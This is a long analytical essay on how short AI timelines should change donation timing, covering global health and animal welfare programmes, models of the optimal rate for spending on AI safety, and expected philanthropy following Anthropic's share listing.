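| Yearly chance that benefits end (h) | Time until an even chance that they have ended | Slow programme | Fast programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 20 | 8 |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.8 | 8 |
| 12.9% | 5 years | 7.2 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 4.9 | 8 |

The two programmes are equally good when h is about 11.4%, which means an even chance that the benefits end within six years. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years, and that it would end the benefits, the fast programme is slightly better.

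Her median matters less than this suggests, because a constant yearly chance that AI will end the benefits leaves only a 6% chance that they last the full twenty years. Suppose she instead sees a 50% chance that they end after exactly five years and a 50% chance that AI never interrupts them. The slow programme is then worth either 5 or 20 units, an average of 12.5, and easily beats the fast one.

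The example also assumes that someone can find a fast programme worth 8 units. In the spending model runs that Cook published with the post, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. With those proportions, the fast programme in the table would be worth 5 units and would do more good than the slow one only if h were nearly 20%. Cook did not estimate the cost-effectiveness of any real fast programme, and warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs.

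Cook also advised funders to prepare for a warning that AGI is a year away. They should then spend everything on fast programmes, which would work only if charities were ready to use the money. The warning may be hard to recognise. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone who trusts that forecast could argue that the warning has already come. But a poor family in Malawi may still need medicine and school fees for years after an AI company automates its research.

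### Whether the benefits would really stop

GiveWell has handled this problem through its discount rate. In 2022 it counted future income gains as worth 4% less for each year of delay, and 1.4 points of that covered the chance that some major change would prevent those gains. The Forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) argued that this allowance was too low. Ajeya Cotra's forecast at the time, an even chance of transformative AI by 2040, implied about 3.8% a year from AI alone. Raising the total rate to 7% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%, because much of the expected benefit comes from children earning more as adults. The engineer's five-year median would imply a far higher rate.

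Commenters on that post doubted that all benefits would end when transformative AI arrived, because it might take years to affect the poorest countries much. If people survived and the slow programme in the table kept helping for five years after AI arrived, it would be worth 11.8 units at the engineer's odds instead of 7.2, and it would beat the fast programme again.

Short timelines may reduce the value of saving lives less than the value of raising incomes. One commenter suggested discounting life-saving programmes only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe, since the people they save might go on to live much longer and better lives. Suppose a mosquito net saves a child who would live another sixty years in a normal world, and AI arrives in five years with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If AI doesn't change survivors' lifespans, the child gains 32.5 years on average. If survivors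 live another 120 years instead of sixty, the average is 62.5, slightly more than in a world without AI. Income gains have no such upside, because a few hundred extra dollars a year matter less to someone AI has already made rich.

This favours mosquito nets over deworming but not over AI safety, because the better the future could be for a child who survives malaria, the more everyone stands to lose from extinction.

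Charity evaluators have published little on how AI should change their estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research group, examined GiveWell's method in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* but spent less time on the part that covers major changes to the world. It expected that it would either have no major recommendations on such parts or find progress hard. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) collected outside evaluations of the review and found disagreement about how to discount health benefits.

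GiveWell is planning well beyond the engineer's five years. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. In an update on its schedule, GiveWell said it had begun spreading its spending over a longer period, partly to avoid running out of money while good grants were still available. Cook advises the opposite. But short timelines weaken the case for malaria prevention less than the case for deworming, because a malaria grant can prevent deaths within a couple of years.

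### The biologist's question

In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) described the choice from an ordinary donor's position. ScienceMon is a biologist in their thirties who works on chronic lung disease, has taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and has "neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction" to work on AI safety. They reasoned that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, they will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly. Both outcomes seemed to favour giving aggressively to global health now.

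That is a good argument against saving the money until 2040, if one of the two extremes is likely. It also counts against slow health programmes. If nobody will need help in 2040, a programme that raises someone's earnings in 2040 does as little good as a gift made that year. The biologist should therefore look for charities that help within a few years. The argument is not a reason to prefer global health to AI safety work, which might make the horrible outcome less likely.

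Caleb Maresca replied that the outcomes need not be so extreme, and that savings could matter more if AI replaced most workers. Cook replied that capital would probably be useless because the most likely outcome was human extinction or loss of control. Cook now agreed that "dumping" money at the last minute was a bit silly, but still thought spending faster and saving less could make sense.

The word "dumping" came from Jackson Wagner. He had commented on Cook's original post that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who expected AGI soon to respond with quick welfare programmes. The biologist felt scolded by the comment. Wagner apologised, said he had meant giant donors such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and called anyone who gives to effective health charities very admirable.

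In a reply, Wagner then questioned whether the biologist had to choose between proven health charities and technical AI safety work that outsiders struggle to evaluate. That choice makes sense for someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone. Such a person can fund alignment research, fund attempts to stop AI development, or accept the outcome and help people in the time left. Wagner expects a transition in which AI changes the economy quickly but ordinary people can still influence what happens, and thinks donors should look for projects that would help poor people during it.

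Charities could lobby for faster drug approval and for quick access to AI-discovered treatments in poor countries. They could also help those countries adopt AI tools that offer medical, farming or business advice. Wagner was unsure that charities could add much to the adoption of these tools, since companies will race to sell them anyway, just as cheap smartphones did more for poor countries than the charity One Laptop per Child.

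Wagner would spend on such work fairly early, because although donors will understand the problems better during the transition, everyone else will have noticed them by then too. Nobody has measured the effects of these suggestions the way GiveWell measures those of mosquito nets, so a donor who chose global health for its evidence would be giving up much of what attracted her.

Coefficient Giving has since offered money for similar projects. In a *Request for Proposals* (2026) by Deena Mousa, it admitted that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and growth "isn't focused on" transformative AI. It expected to spend $10–30 million on projects such as clinical trial networks in poorer countries, because trials might otherwise become the bottleneck once AI speeds up drug discovery. It also asked for research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, including whether to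 weight health very differently relative to income.

One of its scenarios conflicts with the biologist's assumption that people will need less help. AI could take over call-centre and software work before poorer countries find another way to grow their economies, and their governments would lose tax revenue as wages fell. In that case, programmes that raise incomes or support public health might do more good after AI arrives than before.

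### Animal welfare campaigns

Animal charities often win pledges from companies years before any animal benefits. Denkenberger suggested that people with short timelines adjust their giving even within a cause. A computer science student who commented on the post gave the example of campaigns for animal welfare pledges, which may have no effect if companies have many years to meet them.

The most detailed treatment is by Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, which the charity Anima International commissioned. They advised advocates to give almost no weight to effects after AI transforms the world, unless they have a specific reason to think an effect will last. For example, if the economy changed completely, McDonald's might not honour a pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and McDonald's or egg farming might no longer exist.

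An earlier estimate of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that such pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West's alternative was 9 years, which would reduce the benefit to roughly a quarter if each year did equal good. They suggested a discount of about 10% a year. At that rate, a pledge that starts helping hens in five years is worth 41% less than one that starts now. The review took only two or three days, and they were unsure how much the discount would change advocates' priorities.

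Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal work, questioned giving later effects almost no weight. Bollard described six possible worlds in 2050. The pledge would be irrelevant in three of them, for example because no physical humans were left or everyone ate cultivated meat (meat grown from cells). It would still matter in the other three, where McDonald's survived radical change, AGI turned out to be like the internet, or AGI never came. Bollard did not think these three were obviously less likely.

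West answered that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, so they would surely do the same in a complete economic upheaval. Michael Dickens, another commenter, gave a 65% chance to the world with no physical humans, 15% to no AGI, and very little to the other two worlds in which the pledge matters. On Dickens's numbers, a benefit to hens in 2050 should count for about 15% of its face value, though a large enough benefit could still be worth pursuing.

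*What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (Hazo, 2025) compares how soon different kinds of work help animals. Farmers slaughter American beef cattle at 18 to 22 months, so giving up beef today may not reduce the number of cattle for that long. Cage-free barns can take years to build. Cultivated meat and most new laws will probably take too long. A machine that stuns animals before slaughter can help as soon as someone installs it.

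Someone who works on corporate campaigns replied that some of these delays were shorter than Hazo thought. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expanding the supply now takes a year or two. Many companies also phase in cage-free eggs from the day they make the pledge. And changing the breed improves a chicken's life far more than changing how it dies, so the fastest reform may still do less good.

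The Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives producers electrical stunners, often comes up as a charity suited to short timelines. A stunner typically starts working six to eight months after a producer signs an agreement. In a comment on Lizka and West's review, Vasco Grilo calculated that the charity would keep 84% of its cost-effectiveness if benefits after ten years were ignored, but only 34% if benefits after five years were ignored. Because most of the estimated benefit comes after the first five years, someone with the engineer's timelines should discount this programme too.

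Jamie Harris (2025) warned in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. Harris considered switching to quick results reasonable for people who think they cannot influence what happens after AI arrives, but liked this option least because it would make ending factory farming before transformative AI less likely. Harris thinks ending it by then would matter far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years. A participant in the Forum discussion of *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* added that if large funders abandoned a slow field such as wild animal welfare, it might close for good. That would be a serious loss even if the field's work had only a 10% chance of staying relevant for twenty years.

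Animals may still need help after a transition that goes well for people. Maresca made this point to the biologist, and a commenter on Lizka and West's review thought that someone with short timelines who cares mainly about animals should invest now and give later. RobertM, quoted by a commenter under Häberli (2025), *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, instead expects that if people survive, cheap and better cultured meat would replace nearly all animal farming, and preventing the remaining suffering would cost almost nothing. The exception would be a future that locked in bad treatment of animals, and a donor worried about that would have to act before it happened.

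A year after these posts, Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thought funders had still changed too little. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) put the chance of transformative AI within six years at 50% or more. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may become the main obstacle, so Conrad would spend more on policy now. This partly answers Hazo's pessimism, since AI might speed up projects that would otherwise take too long.

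A reader found it "very weird" to accept such short timelines without considering a move to AI grantmaking. Conrad agreed and admitted that staying might be a form of denial, but thought most animal and health grantmakers would do better in the field they know. The engineer has no such expertise and can redirect her $12,000 in an afternoon. If she expects AI to transform the world within five years, she needs some other reason to keep giving to hen welfare or malaria nets, such as doubting that she can tell which AI safety groups do any good.

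## What mathematical models say about how fast to spend

MacAskill thinks a large donor might give 5% of the money before 2030, and Manifund thinks 30–50%. Others have tried to calculate a rate from explicit assumptions. In August 2021, Michael Dickens published a simple model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if AI is coming sooner. Dickens did not trust intuition alone because people reason badly about exponential growth.

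### A fixed pot of money

In the model, all donors to AI safety act together and share a fixed pot of money. Once a decade they decide how much of it to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. Somebody builds AGI at some unknown date. If the donors have not paid for enough research by then, everyone dies. If they have, the AGI is friendly and they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

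The donors know neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research will be enough. Dickens gives both quantities a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median arrival time is 30 years, AGI is as likely to take less than 15 years as more than 60, and it could conceivably take 300. The donors choose the spending plan with the highest average value of

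log(money left when AGI arrives)

where extinction counts as zero. Spending early protects them if AGI comes soon. Waiting lets their investments grow, so they can pay for more research in total and have more left at the end.

| Median arrival of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | At most about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

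The donors invest everything as long as AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. They start spending when the median arrival date is a few decades away. If that date passes without AGI, they slow down again, because under a log-normal distribution the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without AGI.

Dickens found it noteworthy that the spending rate never goes above 5% a year, even with a median AGI timeline of ten years. Donors would still spend about half their money in the first decade. They keep the rest partly because there is a 50% chance that AGI will take longer, which would give their investments time to fund more research, and partly because the model assigns value to money left over after AGI.

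### What the leftover money is worth

William Kiely objected to this last assumption in the comments. He argued that if friendly AGI can prevent all later catastrophes, surviving brings "a future of astronomical value". The donors' remaining money might let people settle space slightly sooner, which is trivial by comparison. Kiely thought the donors should simply maximise the chance of survival, whereas in Dickens's model, he pointed out, they would accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction in exchange for enough extra money.

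Dickens replied that an earlier draft had worked the way Kiely wanted. There, donors spent much more each decade and sometimes spent everything at once, usually in or shortly before the decade of greatest risk. Dickens changed this because donors who can use money only for AI safety will obviously spend a lot on it. After the change, shorter timelines still called for faster spending, which made the result more convincing.

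A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the donors have $10 billion, and investments return 5% a year, or 63% over a decade. AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of the first decade or the end of the second. If the donors have spent $10 billion on research by the time AGI arrives, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Each halving of that total lowers the chance by ten percentage points.

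| What the donors value | Spent in first decade | Spent in second decade | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | $10 billion | Nothing | 80% |
| Log of leftover money, with extinction as zero | $4 billion | $2.6 billion | 70% |

Donors who care only about survival spend everything immediately. Research funded now helps whenever AGI arrives, while saved money helps only if AGI arrives in the second decade, and a 63% gain is too small to make up for that. If investments returned 10% a year instead, the donors would spend 81% in the first decade and save the rest. In Dickens's earlier version, too, the donors spent everything at once only when returns were fairly low and timelines were short.

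Donors who also value leftover money spend only $4 billion in the first decade. They accept a 30% chance of extinction instead of 20% so they will have money to spend if they survive. Kiely objected to this trade.

The size of that trade depends on the unit of money. The example uses units of $100 million, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, surviving with $100 million left counts as no better than extinction. If the donors counted in single dollars, surviving with almost any amount of money would count as far better than extinction, and they would spend about $7 billion in the first decade instead of $4 billion. A low spending rate from a model of this kind may therefore reflect a modest value placed on survival more than anything about AI or investment.

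Kiely also suggested splitting the money between AI safety and other causes, and spending each part at its own rate. Dickens preferred a simpler model because the aim was only to find out whether timelines affect when to give. Both versions support the conclusion that they do. Kiely's objection is a good reason not to treat 5% a year as a ceiling.

### Research, influence and money

A year later, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presented a more detailed model in which the only goal is to raise the chance that AGI goes well. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, through personal relationships or laws.

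The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor, with d set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other disasters that could make the work useless. Q rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder builds up research and influence. The first efforts change little, later ones make a large difference, and then the gains level off.

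Cook and Corlouer assumed strong diminishing returns within each year. In their model, a year's research output grows with that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so ten times as much money buys only about twice as much research. If the funder has $400 million, spending it evenly over ten years produces about five times as much research as spending it all in one year. The funder therefore spreads the money out, even though money has no value after AGI.

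Influence has steeper diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.2, and half of it disappears in about 2.8 years as new AI developers become important. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. The 20% reflects how fast the movement's funds had been growing, including gifts from new donors.

Cook and Corlouer calculated how much of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030:

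| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

About half goes to research and half to influence. They estimated that donors to AI safety were spending at most 3% a year at the time.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but slower spending if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, small amounts of research and influence achieve little. A funder with decades left can invest the money until it has grown enough to make a difference, while a funder who expects AGI in 2030 has no time to do that.

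With medium difficulty and a median timeline of 2030, the best spending plan does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a 2050 median it does only 12% better, so someone with long timelines loses much less by choosing the wrong rate. These gains are relative, so a 39% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%.

The funder should also spend faster if other disasters are more likely, or if it has more money, because more money lets it reach the steep part of the curve sooner. If its money grows more slowly, it should spend more slowly, though still faster than donors were spending in 2022. Cook supplied the estimates for about forty inputs, and admitted to having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

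In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35% because a single plan had to do well on average across many scenarios, including ones with long timelines or easier problems. That average is a poor guide for someone who is confident that AGI will arrive soon.

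### What critics found

Philip Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controlled the entire AI safety budget. But he found mistakes he considered large enough to make the model's figures unreliable.

One mistake concerned the "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows AGI is about to arrive and can quickly spend some of its remaining money. Cook and Corlouer assumed that late research spending would have much steeper diminishing returns, so they raised it to the power of 0.05 instead of 0.3. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $200 million produces 4.9 units of research when spent early and 1.3 when spent late. If it is measured in billions, the same sum produces 0.62 units early and 0.92 late. The choice of unit therefore changes whether early or late spending looks more productive.

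Cook answered that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, so this mistake did not affect them. In a later comment, Cook called that part of the model "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results with a corrected model. The finding that a year's warning would improve the funder's prospects by 56% therefore deserves little weight. The spending rates in the table are more reliable, but they still depend on the guessed inputs.

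A Forum commenter worried, more practically, that lowering standards far enough to spend so much money would be a terrible idea. Donors might already have funded every project they considered worthwhile, or might get a reputation for wasting money. The model assumes that there is always another project to fund, only somewhat worse than the last, and that extra spending never does harm.

The estimate of available money also soon went out of date. Cook assumed that donors had about $4 billion for AI safety, out of $32.3 billion in the whole movement. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared.

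### Later models

In December 2022, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* used the same model to estimate how much a funder loses by being wrong about timelines. Cook compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, then became convinced of the earlier one and changed plans, would do about 40% better. A funder who changed in the opposite direction would do about 20% better.

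If a funder's confidence in the short forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, adjusting the plan gained little or nothing, so donors can choose a reasonable spending rate without an exact forecast. They can lose a lot by being overconfident, however. The worst mistake was to be wrongly confident in short timelines when the safety problem was hard, because the funder would then have spent money that could have grown for years.

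*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much society as a whole should spend. It compares possible gains in living standards from transformative AI with the risk of extinction, and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety. The results are extremely sensitive to how much risk people are willing to take. They support spending more in total but do not provide a yearly schedule for donors.

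Dickens returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, which asks how much of a donor-advised fund to give away each year if the money will be useless after a "singularity". The question was personal because Dickens had earned a large sum at a technology start-up, put much of it into such a fund, and now had little income.

Dickens would give 20% of the fund each year if the singularity were certain to come in five years, and 10% if it were certain to come in ten. If the two dates were equally likely, Dickens would split the fund equally between the two plans, giving 15% of the total a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the singularity then came after five years, a quarter of the money would go unused.

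Dickens applied the same method to a range of possible dates for the singularity, with a median seven years away. The resulting plan was to give about 20% of the starting fund in the first year and less in each later year. Spreading the money evenly over seven years would mean giving about 14% a year, but the first gift is larger because the singularity might come much sooner. Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, since every year without a singularity changes the forecast.

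This 20% is four times the highest rate in Dickens's 2021 model, but the two models were designed for different questions. In the new one, Dickens assumes that giving equal amounts each year would be sensible if the date were known, because early gifts can compound while later ones benefit from better information. The model doesn't calculate whether early or late gifts do more good, and it leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects returns of about 5% a year after inflation, which would barely change the answer, but a commenter who expected far more from AI investments thought the omission was important.

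### What the models leave out

Dickens's 2021 model and Cook and Corlouer's model both treat all donors as a single donor. Trammell pointed out that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the calculation a game theory problem and much harder to solve. Cook thought the simplification worked well enough for AI safety because the donors share a goal.

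These two models also assume that research is done as soon as it is funded. Dickens assumed that donors could buy any amount of research at once, while Cook and Corlouer assumed that large yearly sums are spent less efficiently. Real projects take time, which is a reason to spend earlier than the models imply, though it also makes a very large sum harder to spend well.

Cook and Corlouer considered the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. If universities and AI companies do most of the necessary work, the funder's timing hardly matters. The model also gives the funder no way to delay AGI, for example by supporting new laws. They doubted that adding one would change the results much for short timelines, because donors probably could not delay AGI by much.

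The main models also leave out the cheap AI labour and very high investment returns behind MacAskill's case for waiting, which is a more serious omission for his dispute with Manifund. His 5% before the end of 2029 is about 1.5% a year, far below every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table, even the one for AGI in 2050. Because of this omission, the models' higher rates do not show that he is wrong.

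*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent forecasting methods now give earlier dates for AGI than before, and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. Dickens's 2021 model has only one spending decision per decade, so it cannot distinguish AGI in two years from AGI in nine. Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline had a median of 2030, which was eight years away when they chose it. An eight-year median today would be 2034, much later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

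Their table suggests that a funder who expects AGI in 2028 should now spend even more than 35% a year. How much more depends on how quickly organisations can use the money, which these models describe poorly. The amount of money has also changed. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at roughly $400 billion. Even if only a twentieth of that goes to AI safety, that is $20 billion, five times the $4 billion in the 2022 model.

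*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought, argues that people who are unsure about timelines should weigh how likely each one is and how much their resources could accomplish in it. Cook and Corlouer examined one version of this trade-off, in which a funder expects AGI soon but saves in case it comes late. They found that saving was only occasionally the better choice, for instance when success was very unlikely in the short run but a few decades of work could greatly improve the odds.

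### From a community to one household

At a rate of 5%, the engineer would give away $10,000 of her $200,000 this year, and at 35% she would give $70,000. Neither figure is a sensible guide for her, because the community's funds contain only money that donors have already set aside for AI safety, while her savings also have to support her if she loses her job. Her donations also come out of her salary.

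The closest thing she has to such a pot is the $60,000 she expects to donate over the next five years. Her usual $12,000 donation already spends 20% of it in the first year, the same share as in Dickens's 2026 model. To reach 35%, she would have to find another $9,000 this year and give $21,000.

Diminishing returns also affect the engineer differently from donors as a group. Suppose the group should spend 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million a year, but actually spends 3%, or $120 million. With Cook and Corlouer's power of 0.3 for research, an extra dollar on top of $120 million buys about 2.3 times as much research as one on top of $400 million. The group should stop increasing its spending at $400 million. The engineer could give her entire $60,000 without noticeably reducing what the next dollar buys, so the R × s × v rule suits her better than a community spending rate.

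By this argument, a donor who thinks the community is spending too slowly should give all her donation money now, even though the best rate for the community is 10%, and one who thinks it is spending too fast should keep all of it for later. Cook argued similarly in 2022 that donors were spending so little that a push for more spending made sense even for people with medium timelines.

A small donor may still prefer to spread her gifts out. She could learn which organisations are good, or she might need the money for rent. Dickens's reason for giving gradually, uncertainty about whether early or late gifts do more good, also applies to her. The community models do not measure these reasons for caution about her own choices.

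Her working time may matter more than her savings. One commenter on Dickens's 2021 post argued that AI safety was short of people more than money, and asked whether the same model could show how to divide work between research and recruiting. Dickens tried it with a 2050 median and assumed that recruiting and training would increase the available labour by 20% a year. In the model, the best plan was to spend all labour on recruiting and training until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

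Cook and Corlouer built a second model for similar choices, which Cook considers more applicable to individuals and small teams. In each period, people can either build their "capacity", which includes skills, trust and money, or use some of it on work that reduces AI risk immediately. They should use 5–10% of their capacity each year if their median is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. For the engineer, spending $10,000 on training in AI safety would build capacity, while taking unpaid leave to help with a safety project would use it. With five years left, she has less time to benefit from the training than someone with a 2030 median had in 2022.

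## Whether other donors' money will make early gifts worth more

The spending models treat all donors to a cause as a single donor, but each donor has to guess what the others will do. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman expected other donors to give far more soon. Many Anthropic employees shared his outlook, and they could sell shares and donate the proceeds once the company was listed on the stock market. A forecasting market put the median date for a listing at June 2027. Kaufman thought his own donations would do much more good before that money arrived, so he considered dipping into his savings.

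### The case for giving first

Kaufman considered a donor with $200,000 and a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He compared giving all $200,000 now with giving half each year. The second $100,000 raises the charity's funding by 9% if it is given this year but by only 1% if it is given next year, so he would give everything now.

A commenter asked how quickly the value of extra money falls at the charities effective altruists usually support. Kaufman replied that his argument was less about this than about smoother funding being more useful to a project. But the two are hard to separate. If every dollar did the same good in either year, a charity would achieve as much with $1.1 million followed by $10.1 million as with $1.2 million followed by $10 million. Smoothing helps because a charity with little money leaves better projects unfunded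 than one with more, and because sudden growth is difficult. Giving the extra $100,000 in the first year instead of the second reduces the jump in funding from about ninefold to about eightfold.

The donor could also invest the second $100,000 for a year. If the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of its budget, the investment would have to grow ninefold to do as much good as giving now. If the good grows with the square root of the budget, threefold growth would be enough.

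Nine years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had announced in its *Front-loading my personal giving this year* that he would give two years' worth of donations in 2016 and skip 2017. His main reason was that Donald Trump's tax plans might reduce the benefit of deducting gifts. But he also expected more donors to discover the unusual opportunities he liked, which would leave weaker ones for him. If not for his personal circumstances, he would have moved three years of giving forward, but no more, because too much could change after that.

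### How much a shrinking share matters

Manifund used a similar argument against MacAskill's proposal that large donors invest now and give during an intelligence explosion. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until her investments have grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion, but other donors may by then be giving $1 trillion a year, so her share would be only 1%.

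Her share of the total falls because many people who have promised to donate cannot yet sell their stock in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies. Manifund estimates that $100 billion a year is waiting to arrive from these donors. Even if nobody's investments grew, her $1 billion would be only 1% of the total. Manifund points out that a boom in AI stocks would not cause this fall, because future donors who take AI seriously already own AI investments and the boom would multiply their money as well as hers.

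Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all funding. That is roughly true if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total funding adds the same amount of good. Under square-root returns, four times the money does twice as much good. Under linear returns, every dollar does the same amount of good. The table shows how much good the donor adds in each case, in billions of dollars. The last column is a variation on Manifund's example, in which other donors give $50 billion a year later instead of $1 trillion. Only figures in the same row can be compared.

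| Returns | 1 added to 1 now | 10 added to 1,000 later | 10 added to 50 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Square root | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Linear | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If other donors give $1 trillion a year, giving now does about seventy times as much good as waiting under logarithmic returns and 2.6 times as much under square-root returns. Under linear returns, waiting does ten times as much good as giving now. The two do equal good if doubling a field's money increases the good it does by about 57%. A donor who expects a larger increase should wait, even if her share of the funding falls to 1%.

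The $50 billion column matters because Manifund's totals seem to cover different sets of causes. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $1 billion can be half of all funding only in a narrow field such as AI safety. But the $100 billion a year would go to every cause the new donors care about. If a twentieth of it went to the donor's field and that amount then grew tenfold, other donors would be giving $50 billion there. Waiting would then be better under square-root returns, but giving now would still be better under logarithmic returns.

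### What people doubted in December 2025

Kaufman acknowledged that his forecast could fail if Anthropic collapsed, the listing took years, or the employees wanted to fund different things. Readers of his post expanded on each of these possibilities.

Michael Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028, a 20% chance of doing so later and a 50% chance of never doing so, since it might go bankrupt or build AGI first. He thought that effective altruists had relied too heavily on money from FTX, and that young, unprofitable, fast-growing companies often fail even without fraud. Another commenter replied that employees could sell shares even if the company stayed private, and that OpenAI's staff had recently sold $6.6 billion worth.

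Kaufman's argument for giving early can hold even when the chance of new money is low. Suppose other donors give his example charity only $1 million in the second year as well. A donor who gave everything in the first year would then have done better to split her gift, because $1.1 million in each year is better than $1.2 million followed by $1 million. But under logarithmic returns, she loses only about a ninth of what she would gain if the $10 million arrived. Giving early is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the larger sum is above about 10%, or 16% if she could have earned 7% on the money she held back. Dickens's 30% chance, spread evenly over three years, is about 10% a year, so at those odds giving a year earlier was close to break-even.

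Nick Laing doubted that the employees would give much even if they became rich. Laing argued that most people who come into a fortune become more selfish and find reasons to keep what they had meant to give away. Laing said that surprisingly few people under forty have donated millions after a windfall, and named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, as a rare exception.

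Vasco Grilo questioned whether an individual could gain anything by moving money between years. Large funders such as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can make the same forecast as Kaufman, and ideally they would already have shifted their spending until an extra dollar would do as much good in either year. Grilo accepted that their forecasts might be wrong, but would have been a bit surprised if the error were large enough for the value of a dollar to fall significantly between 2025 and 2026. Grilo also estimated all funding related to effective altruism at about $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase in one year, as in Kaufman's example, would require donations worth 3% of Anthropic's $300 billion valuation.

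David Manheim pointed out that the new money would not reach every cause. A donor who supports Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, should not expect funding from Anthropic's wealth to help. A donor who values interpretability research should expect a lot of new funding for it, and could prepare by paying to train researchers now. Manheim also suggested funding new, risky animal welfare groups that might be ready to use larger donations a year later.

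### Anthropic's listing and its promises

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used less than a year before. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on 23 November. At that price, three groups of shares could eventually go to charity:

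| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge | About $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund received 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the listing price. If so, the shares would have to reach $124.50 for the first addition. The fund might give large sums to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, and Anthropic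 says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares under its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. When the shares traded at about $95, the employees' own pledges were worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion, according to an outside estimate.

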